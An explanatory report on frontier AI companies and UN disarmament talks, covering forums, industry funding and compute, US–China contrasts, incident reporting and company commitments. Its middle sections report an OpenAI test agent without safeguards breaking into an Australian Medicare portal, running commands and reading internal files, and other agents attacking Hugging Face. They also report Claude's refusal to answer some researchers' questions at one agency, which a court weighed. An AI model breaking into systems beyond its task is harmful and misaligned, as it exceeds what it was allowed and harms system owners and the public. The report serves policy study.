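# Private companies in frontier AI development and their place in UN disarmament talks

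## Frontier AI companies and the UN bodies that deal with weapons

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies train almost all of them. The United Nations bodies that deal with weapons and international security have only states as members, and they developed when governments made, bought or closely controlled most of the arms under discussion. Since 2023, diplomats in these bodies have spent increasing time on AI and have had to work out what place, if any, the companies should have in the talks.

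### Frontier AI and the companies involved

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes frontier AI as the most advanced general-purpose systems, which can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models. Two parts of this definition matter for diplomacy. "General-purpose" means that the same model drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about chemistry, so nobody can tell from its design how it will eventually be used. The word "today's" means that the definition changes over time. A model at the frontier in 2024 is ordinary now, and a UN text that relies on the term will cover a different set of models each year.

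Frontier AI also differs from military AI, though the two overlap. A drone can recognise tanks using a small image classifier that is not frontier AI, and most uses of frontier models have nothing to do with armed forces. The companies become relevant to disarmament talks where frontier models are put to military use.

Several kinds of company have a hand in it, and they know and control different things:

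- Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, train the models. They choose the training data, test what a model can do before anyone else sees it, and decide which requests it should refuse. How much they control afterwards depends on the form of release. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off a customer. One that publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as DeepSeek does, cannot take them back.
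- Cloud and chip suppliers provide the computing power. Nvidia designs chips; Amazon and Microsoft rent out data centres. They can know who buys or rents computing power on a large scale, though often not what for.
- Defence technology firms, such as Palantir, Anduril or Helsing, build models into military systems. They know how a model behaves once somebody connects it to sensors, maps and weapons, which the original developer may never see.
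- Investors pay for all of this and can attach conditions to their money.

One company can fill several of these roles. Google trains frontier models, designs chips, rents out data centres and holds a stake in Anthropic. An invitation to "industry" therefore does little to establish who will attend or what they will be able to explain. When UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announced consultations on responsible company behaviour in October 2026, its head, Robin Geiss, named defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). He left room for others but did not name cloud or chip suppliers, and frontier developers would have to count as "software developers".

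### How a civilian model becomes a security matter

Suppose a company trains a language model for office work, and it turns out to be good at summarising long documents. A law firm pays to run its contracts through it. A defence technology firm licenses the same model through a cloud supplier and connects it to intercepted messages, drone reports and maps. An intelligence officer asks for a list of buildings that an armed group probably uses, and a commander picks targets from the list. Nobody has retrained the model, the bomb is ordinary, and a human decided to drop it. But a misread address that would have taken the law firm an hour to check can now lead the commander to bomb the wrong house and kill a family.

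The invented case is made up of real elements. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that weapon systems running on models from civilian settings may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions and blur human accountability. In the General Assembly's October 2026 debate, Pakistan's delegation pointed out that armed forces already use AI to identify targets, as reported in PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

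Diplomats would class this example as AI in the military domain, the UN's term for all military uses of AI, and not as a lethal autonomous weapons system, which selects and attacks targets without further human action, because here a person made the choice. States insisted on this distinction when the UN asked for their views. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025) records that they described military AI as the wider subject, with uses in intelligence, logistics, maintenance and training. Several were also particularly worried about civilian applications, and thought generative AI could add complexity and uncertainty to a conflict. The technical risks they listed include excessive reliance on outside providers.

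The same office model can also become a security matter when no army is involved. Geiss told reporters that armed groups already use AI for planning, operations and logistics, and several states told the Secretary-General that they feared AI could help someone develop a biological weapon. In such cases there is no defence ministry involved and no procurement contract in which to set conditions, so much depends on what the developer tested for and what safeguards it built in. The European Union has applied this reasoning to the civilian market. Bruun and colleagues explain that its voluntary code of practice directs developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess four dangers by default. Two of them, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and cyber offence, would also fit the agenda of a disarmament meeting. The other two are loss of human control and harmful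 manipulation.

### What the UN's disarmament bodies do

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists three principal disarmament bodies: the General Assembly with its First Committee, the Disarmament Commission, and the Conference on Disarmament. The UN's disarmament work also involves a weapons treaty with its own meetings, the part of the UN Secretariat that organizes the meetings, and a research institute.

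The First Committee is a deliberative body of all 193 member states. Each autumn they hold a general debate and thematic discussions, then vote on draft resolutions, which go to the full Assembly. These resolutions do not bind states as a treaty would, but they can lead to further talks. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted the committee's resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, as recorded in the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution led to three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, which were open to industry.

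The Disarmament Commission is a deliberative body of all UN member states. It meets for about three weeks each spring and makes recommendations by consensus. In 2026, many states wanted it to take up emerging technologies, but the United States opposed the agenda item, and the Commission could meet only informally to discuss its working methods, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

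The Conference on Disarmament is a negotiating body with 65 members that works by consensus. UNODA credits it and its predecessors with negotiating the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear testing, the last of which dates from 1996. None of the seven items on the Conference's agenda mentions AI, though one covers new types of weapons of mass destruction.

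States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The talks have fallen somewhere between deliberation and negotiation. In November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two more years elaborating an instrument, but left open whether it should be binding. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations, a figure that the International Committee of the Red Cross cited in its response, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). That much support is enough to pass a resolution in New York, but any single country can block an agreement in the CCW, as Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes.

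UNODA does administrative work and UNIDIR does research, but neither can adopt rules for states. UNODA's staff serve as secretariat to the Conference on Disarmament, and in February 2025 UNODA wrote to governments, civil society and industry to collect views on military AI. UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN that relies on voluntary contributions. In June 2026 it opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security.

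The two established forums for writing treaty text, the Conference on Disarmament and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), both give each member a veto. The First Committee can adopt resolutions over objections, but they are not binding. States can get around these limits by negotiating through the General Assembly, or outside the UN as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

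### The Security Council

Although the Security Council is not a disarmament body, Article 26 of the UN Charter gives it the task of drawing up plans for a system to regulate armaments. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2022) traces this role back to the Council's first years. The Council can also impose duties on every state. The most relevant precedent is Resolution 1540 of 2004, which, according to UNODA's *Disarmament in the Security Council*, obliges states not to support non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

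The Security Council has so far mostly listened on AI. Britain convened its first formal meeting on the subject in 2023, the United States another in 2024 and South Korea a third in September 2025, which was not meant to produce a decision. On 23 September 2026 the Council heard from company leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. A European diplomat explained the reasoning beforehand in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond*, saying that the Council's mandate covers both a loss of control over AI that threatens the security of states and the possibility that interacting algorithms might one day set off a war. This argument about keeping the peace gives the Council grounds to question company chiefs, but does not make it a place where states negotiate detailed limits on military AI.

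### Military and non-military talks

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the UN's two newer AI bodies, and its preamble limits their activities to the non-military domain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments and "all relevant stakeholders", including companies.

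Governments had reasons to keep military AI out of the resolution. Few want a scientific panel or a public meeting looking into their defence programmes, and the exclusion probably helped the resolution pass without a vote, whereas the military AI text drew five votes against it a little over three months later. The exclusion did not prevent later disputes over civilian AI. The United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, after objections from the United States and the European Union.

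The split would do little harm if every product had a single purpose, as a missile or a medical scanner does, but a general-purpose model like the office model falls on both sides. The Global Dialogue can discuss how the developer tests the model and how open the developer should be about the results, but not how the intelligence officer uses the model. The CCW cannot easily cover that use either, since a human picks the targets and the system is not an autonomous weapon. That leaves the General Assembly's military AI talks, which are the youngest and least settled of these processes. The First Committee provided for a structured dialogue to follow them up only in October 2026.

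It is unclear how far the UN talks will extend to the companies that develop AI. Many states told the Secretary-General that rules should apply to the applications and uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Many also wanted rules for the entire life cycle, from before the design stage to decommissioning. These positions are in tension, because rules on use would fall on defence ministries and their contractors, while life-cycle rules would fall partly on companies that may have trained their models with no military customer in mind. Those companies' choices still matter. ABC News quotes Geiss as saying that company decisions on design and development determine whether military AI is reliable and can operate in line with international law.

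Knowledge about the models themselves is most of what gets lost between the UN's talks on civilian AI and its talks on international security. Tests of whether a model can find weaknesses in software, or guide a beginner through work with a pathogen, are relevant to both, yet no UN body clearly has the task of passing the results from one set of talks to the other. Some of this information is shared informally. For example, Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, was due to brief the Security Council alongside the company chiefs in September 2026. But an occasional briefing provides only a limited link, and much of the underlying information is held by the developers, who are not members of the institutions on either side.

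### The decisions to be made

A diplomat or UN official who wants to involve companies, or to resist involving them, faces five decisions. This order works best because each decision narrows the options for the next.

1. Purpose. States may want technical facts from companies, or a promise about their conduct, or help in putting an agreement into practice. They may also conclude that they need nothing that governments cannot obtain for themselves, in which case the remaining decisions fall away.
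2. Forum. A request for information fits a research institute or an informal meeting. Treaty language needs a body in which states negotiate, and there the rules on who may attend and speak are tighter.
3. Participants. A developer can explain what a model does in testing, while a defence technology firm can explain what happened when soldiers used it. The purpose decides which of them a meeting needs, and whether it also needs suppliers or investors.
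4. Safeguards. Companies have products to sell and regulations to fear. States have to decide what a company must disclose, who else should be in the room to contradict it, and at what point it should leave.
5. Commitments. A company that gains access to diplomats gains something of value. States can ask for something in return, and they need some way of finding out whether they got it.

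## Why private companies lead frontier AI development

Companies matter to the UN's weapons talks because they build frontier AI models and own most of the computers those models need. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), companies on their own produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025. Universities produced one on their own and five with companies, and other organisations produced two. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and the Chinese firm Alibaba for 11.

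Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases on AI models and computing, hand-picked the 95 models for technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation, so a model can be notable without being at the frontier. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) classifies models by where their authors work, so a company's model would count as industry even if a government paid for it.

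Ownership of computing power has also shifted towards companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on about 500 machines, each with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it started up. Companies owned less than 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in early 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of existing capacity, but governments publicise their machines more readily than companies do, so a fuller count would probably raise the private share. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. However, it also concludes that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers.

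These counts are not independent, since Stanford uses Epoch AI's list and several of Pilz's co-authors work at Epoch AI. Capital spending is a useful check because companies report it to their shareholders. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the plans for 2026 as they stood in October: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta, a total of $720–740 billion. Some of this pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but most of it goes on chips and data centres.

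Public research budgets are far smaller. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for every field of science, has roughly €95 billion for the seven years from 2021 to 2027. The US National Science Foundation, which supports university research in computing and most other sciences, has had about $9 billion a year. The four companies plan to spend that annual amount every four or five days. AI receives only part of either public budget, so the gap in AI spending is wider.

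### Where the money comes from

Companies took the lead through a cycle in which each model helps pay for the next. According to Pilz and colleagues, investment buys better infrastructure, which produces more capable systems, which attract users and more investment. Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026 ahead of a planned stock market listing, show these steps in one company.

The cost of training rises quickly because developers get better models by using more computing power. Pilz and colleagues report that the amount used for notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year. Better chips account for only part of this growth. The performance of each chip in the leading machines rose by a factor of 1.6 a year, so developers also bought 1.6 times as many chips each year and ran them for longer. The hardware cost of a leading machine has risen by a factor of 1.9 a year.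 At that rate it multiplies by about 25 in five years, and a research budget that grows a few per cent a year soon cannot cover it.

Developers then need funding before they have many customers. Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, but spent more than ten times as much, $433 million, on computing that year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Investors covered the difference. OpenAI was still spending far more than it earned in 2025, with revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to press reports of its accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing power and owns part of it.

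If the model sells, revenue begins to cover the cost. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned about two dollars, with revenue of $11.6 billion against computing costs of $5.6 billion, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Most of the company's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year was an accounting charge, recorded because the notes that investors can convert into shares became more valuable. Its operating loss for the first half of the year was $693 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

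Sales also make it easier to raise money. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments when it filed for its listing. This has let it reserve computing power years ahead. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all of them for computing.

Besides revenue, customers provide questions and corrections that show a developer where its model fails, though companies publish little about how much this helps. In its prospectus, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint thinks this probably includes rival laboratories that train their own models on its models' answers, which would be indirect evidence that a model's output is valuable as training material. A developer that sells access therefore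 also loses some of its lead. Revenue also helps a developer recruit engineers. A company with annual revenue of $6.6 million per employee can offer salaries that no university can match and give its engineers its best models to work with. Anthropic attributes 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026 to its own models, though this figure comes from a document written to attract investors.

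Private AI development depends on investors' willingness to keep funding it, which showed signs of weakening in late 2026. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta made $497 billion of capital investments in the first nine months of the year, nearly all of the $498 billion in cash their businesses generated, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish article on their results. A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. Companies have turned to borrowing and share sales to keep investing. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the same four firms and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds over the nine months, and Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. A long fall in the markets would slow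 private development, and companies would find it hard to cut spending quickly. About 70%, by value, of the infrastructure contracts in Anthropic's first filing, for example, cannot be cancelled. Diplomats planning a process of several years should allow for the possibility that some of today's developers will merge, shrink or need government help before it ends.

### What a public frontier machine would cost

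Suppose a government wanted to own one leading-class AI supercomputer in 2026 for its universities and public laboratories. Roughly estimating the annual cost requires four assumptions.

- Hardware: $14 billion, the figure that Pilz and colleagues reach by extending past trends to June 2026. If the chips stay useful for four years, this comes to $3.5 billion a year.
- Building: $6 billion. The same authors expect such a machine to need 600 megawatts and put the cost of a data centre at about $10 billion per gigawatt. Over 15 years, this comes to $0.4 billion a year.
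- Electricity: about $0.4 billion a year, if the machine runs at full power all year and a megawatt-hour costs $70.
- Staff, data and interest: nothing. This is unrealistic and makes the result too low.

The total is about $4.3 billion a year, nearly half of the National Science Foundation's $9 billion budget for all the sciences it supports. The hardware figure is the least certain part. Pilz and colleagues think 90% of their cost estimates for existing machines are within a factor of three of the true cost, and an extrapolation is less certain. If the hardware figure alone is off by a factor of three, the total could be anywhere from about a fifth of the agency's budget to more than all of it. The initial outlay of $20 billion is less than Amazon's planned capital spending for five weeks.

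A single training run is much cheaper. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. If that ratio still holds, a final run of 100 days on a tenth of the machine would cost around $120 million, which many governments could afford. But many experiments come before the final run, some of which fail, and a public laboratory would need to repeat the whole effort every year or so to stay at the frontier. A company can use the rest of its machine to serve paying customers in the meantime.

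The usual explanation for the companies' lead, that only they can afford frontier AI, is true of most countries but not of the largest ones. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence, which is more than the four companies together plan to spend. Congress could pay for a public frontier laboratory, but it has had little reason to as long as investors carry the risk and the government can buy the results.

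### Why nuclear weapons developed differently

The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. That is more than $30 billion in today's money, or what the four technology companies plan to spend every two to three weeks in 2026. Private firms did much of the work then too. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. But they worked as contractors for the government, which owned the plants, chose the goal, paid for the work and decided who could know about the project.

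After the war, Congress wrote this arrangement into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act gave the government ownership of fissile material and of nearly all the facilities that could produce it, and made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, no matter who had discovered it. Congress let companies build and own power reactors under licence from 1954, but by then the state had firm control of the weapons programme.

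Three differences from nuclear weapons help explain why private companies lead AI development. In 1945 nobody outside the government wanted to buy plutonium, whereas companies can sell a language model to offices and households as soon as it works. Researchers also published the methods behind today's models largely in the open, so little was left to classify by the time governments saw a security problem. Fissile material is scarce and hard to produce, while a trained model is a file that can be copied by anyone who has it.

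When American and Soviet officials negotiated limits on nuclear weapons, their governments owned the weapons and employed or supervised the people who understood them. Private companies lead frontier AI development, so a delegation that wants to know what a frontier model can do may have to ask the company that trained it. Chemical weapons are a closer parallel to AI, because private industry owns many of the relevant plants and inspectors visit them.

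The US government has also built large AI supercomputers. El Capitan, the largest public-sector one that Pilz and colleagues found, is at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. It cost about $600 million and had 22% of the performance of Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built for about $7 billion. In 2019 the leading machine in their data was still Summit, a government supercomputer at Oak Ridge.

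### What governments still control

Governments paid for the early research on which private AI development builds. The US Defense Department's research agency supported university AI laboratories from the 1960s, and Canadian public money helped keep neural network research alive in the 2000s, when few companies were interested. Universities also led in building models until fairly recently. Their share of large-scale models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023, according to an older count that Pilz and colleagues cite. This history is a good argument for giving the public a say in how companies use the results, but it gives governments no practical control, because the grants came without rights over what others later built on the published work.

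Military contracts give governments limited influence over frontier AI developers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For Anthropic, the full amount would be less than 2% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A developer that large can afford to lose a defence contract, and some developers have set limits on what armed forces may do with their models. Smaller defence technology firms are in a much weaker position because they may have only one or two governments as customers.

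Governments have a stronger hold on chips. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Because so few companies supply these chips, the United States has been able to restrict what Chinese companies can buy, including some chipmaking equipment. Pilz and colleagues judge that this has made large machines more expensive in China and reduced their number. They add that the United States could also refuse chips to other governments' projects, such as those in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, if it saw them as a threat to its lead.

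The controls have gaps. They forbid selling the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but, as LaC News24 notes, still let those companies use such chips over the internet. Some chips also seem to be smuggled into China. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds this consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, although trade statistics can also differ for innocent reasons. Even controls without gaps would limit only how much computing power a company can get, not what the company does with it.

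Governments have more direct control over computing power when they own the computers. France, Britain and several Gulf states have begun to invest in their own AI infrastructure, but most of their projects are small compared with the leading American machines. A machine that is large today will also be ordinary in two or three years, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Governments can instead rent computing power from cloud companies.

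Finally, governments can make law. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that made developers report their largest training runs to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A state can therefore demand information from frontier developers, but an election may end the requirement. States might also want such information from a UN process. Pilz and colleagues warn that governments increasingly lack data even on the AI infrastructure within their own borders, and they suggest compulsory reporting as a remedy.

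### How the United States and China differ

Private companies lead in both countries, but they do not have the same freedom.

| Decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What to train, and on which data | The company | The company, within content rules and state industrial plans |
| Whether and how to release a model | The company; no federal law requires a licence | The company, but most public services must first pass a security assessment and register with the regulator |
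| What to disclose | Mostly the company; California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks | The company decides what the public learns; the regulator can demand more |
| Access to advanced chips | Companies buy freely at home; the government controls exports | US controls restrict purchases abroad; the government supports domestic chipmakers |
| Military use | The government chooses its suppliers; a company can set terms or decline | The government chooses its suppliers; a company has little room to refuse |

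In the United States, a small number of people hold much of the information about frontier AI and much of the control over it. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models. At Anthropic, for example, the seven founders together hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and any four of them can decide an ordinary question.

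Chinese developers are also mostly private. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba is a listed company that made its money in online shopping. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, and part of that comes from government customers. Sales and investment therefore provide less money than in the United States, and state support probably matters more. In 2024, for instance, the government set up a third national fund for the chip industry with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), which is less than a quarter of what Amazon alone plans to spend in 2026.

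Outsiders cannot easily judge how closely the Chinese state directs particular laboratories. Chinese owners of supercomputers stopped submitting their machines to the main international ranking in 2022, presumably to avoid attention and US sanctions. The government can intervene through regulators, state investors and a 2017 law that obliges organisations to assist intelligence work, but it does not necessarily plan every model. Diplomats can most safely assume that a Chinese company will make no promise in a UN meeting that its government opposes. An American company might well make a promise that the US government opposes, and that promise would not bind the US government.

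Neither government can recall published weights, and Chinese companies publish them more often than their leading American competitors. By October 2026, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the strongest openly available model in Epoch AI's measure of cyber capabilities. It performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Either government could forbid such a release in advance, but an agreement reached after the release would have to cover the model's users as well as its developer.

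## Deciding whether and why to involve companies

Governments have five possible reasons to talk to frontier developers about international security: to learn what models can do, hear about incidents early, find out whether a proposed rule would work, obtain commitments, or hold the companies to account. Each calls for a different kind of contact, and some conflict with others. For example, an engineer who has come to explain a failure will say less if the delegates are also collecting evidence against the company.

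Two disputes in 2026 are relevant to these purposes. In June, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, broke into an Australian government website. The government learned of it almost three months later. In March, the US Department of Defense barred Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to lift two limits on the military use of its models.

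### Learning what models can do

Developers run some versions of their models that they never release. The agent in the Australian case was one of these, and it lacked the usual safeguards. A ministry that tests the public product will therefore learn how the model behaves with its safeguards on, but not what it would do for a thief who had copied the weights.

For this purpose states need a technical briefing. The company should send its test results in advance, and independent researchers should be present to point out what the tests left out. The meeting can be informal because delegates don't have to agree on anything. But they do need precise questions, such as how often a model entered a computer system without permission, in how many attempts and with which safeguards on. Such questions should get them numbers that another laboratory can try to reproduce, while asking whether the model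 is dangerous will get them reassurance.

States can learn some of this without the companies. The UN's Scientific Panel can assess published evidence on civilian AI for all states, but the most useful test results are often unpublished.

### Hearing early of incidents

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, the OpenAI agent was looking up figures on public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public reporting page, read parts of internal program files and left a small test file behind. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

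Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Time since previous step | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | – | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 12 August | 54 days | 54 |
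| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare | 10 September | 29 days | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 1.5 days | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 days | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 19 September | 4 days | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States. Counting from that date, the email came 84 days later.

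The delays had different causes. For up to 54 days OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It found out only when it reviewed old test and training runs, after other OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It then took another 29 days to tell Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that summarises the company's account. The last nine days of delay occurred within the government. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day, and the news then took more than a week to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute.

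A rule that developers must report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it would have brought the email forward to 15 August, 26 days earlier but still 57 days after the breach. A faster response would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely while they were running, and Australia to have a contact address with someone on duty.

Early warning needs a standing channel, with a named officer on each side, an agreed threshold for what to report, and permission to send incomplete information. Diplomats could set up this channel at a yearly conference, but the conference could not replace it. The UN already has a directory of government contact points for computer attacks. Russia proposed it, as its diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov noted in the First Committee (*Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2025). The directory links only governments,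 so a developer's warning would first have to reach one of them.

The Medicare breach did little damage and would be hard to describe as a disarmament matter. But if an AI agent entered a military network during a crisis, the officials who found the traces might well blame a hostile state. The developer could be the only party able to correct them, and 29 days would be far too long for those officials to wait.

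### Testing whether a rule would work

People who draft rules need to know what a developer can still do after delivering a model. A rule might, for example, require developers to prevent the misuse of their models in war. A developer can do this while it hosts the model on its own servers, but may be unable to see how the model is used if an army runs it on a closed network.

The outcome of the Anthropic litigation depended partly on how much control a developer keeps over a model after delivery. The US government first claimed that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, its model for government users, after deployment, but later abandoned the claim. The court still found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This ought to worry anyone drafting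 a life-cycle rule, because if a treaty required developers to keep some control over a model after delivery, a defence ministry could treat that control as a reason not to buy it.

Companies can help most by commenting in writing on a draft and then defending their comments at a workshop that procurement officials should also attend. A developer that publishes its model weights will object to different clauses from one that keeps them private, and a defence technology firm will know which conditions soldiers would ignore. Every company has a reason to call an expensive rule impossible. States should therefore ask for explanations that an engineer outside the company can check, and then negotiate the text without the companies.

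### Obtaining commitments

A promise from a developer is attractive because the developer can change what its model refuses to do, or whom it serves, within weeks, whereas states may take years to agree on a treaty. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some indication of how far such a promise can be relied on when the company's own government dislikes it.

The US military was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, in classified systems. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two: mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the company rejected Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand to remove its limits on those uses. Hegseth announced at the end of the month that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain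 risk, and did so formally on 3 March under two laws.

The courts have since disagreed about the two designations. In August a federal court in California struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The government had argued that soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The judges found this concern reasonable and held that the law did not require bad intent by the company, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The evidence they relied on included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that Anthropic later resolved such problems.

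Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation upheld in September remains in force.

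Anthropic had leverage. It turned down one of the world's largest military buyers, and the Pentagon responded by excluding its products, but this did not give the military a version of Claude without limits. The government kept using ClaudeGov after the designation. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

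Anthropic's leverage did not extend to what the US military does. The Pentagon also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it could turn to other suppliers. It could also draw third parties into the dispute, since its contractors may now have to find out where they use Anthropic's products, report it and stop. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, told the court that companies cannot keep their safety promises if the Pentagon can exclude them over any safeguard it dislikes.

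A diplomat who wants a commitment on military use should get it in writing, in specific terms, from someone with the authority to bind the company. They should also ask the company's home government whether it would penalise the company for keeping the commitment. If the government refuses to answer, the commitment may still be worth having, but other states should not rely on it for their security.

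### Holding companies to account

Governments can punish a company, but the company usually holds the evidence, such as logs of what an agent did and messages showing when staff knew about it. Australia has set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether the Medicare breach was a crime. The details of the delay came out because a senator asked for the correspondence and a minister tabled it. Australia could do this under its own laws and parliamentary rules, but the UN's disarmament bodies have no comparable power to make a company hand over its records.

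They can still question a company in public and agree on a standard for judging its answers. At the informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, the British campaign group Privacy International proposed an existing one, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, as set out in its paper *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026). Under these principles, which are not binding, every company should look for and prevent harm its business may do to people.

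Public questioning of companies needs to be somewhat separate from the channel they use to report incidents. If a company expects its first, partly checked report to be used in a prosecution, it will let its lawyers rewrite the report, which will add to the delay. Aviation authorities separate accident investigations from questions of blame for much the same reason.

### The case for keeping companies out

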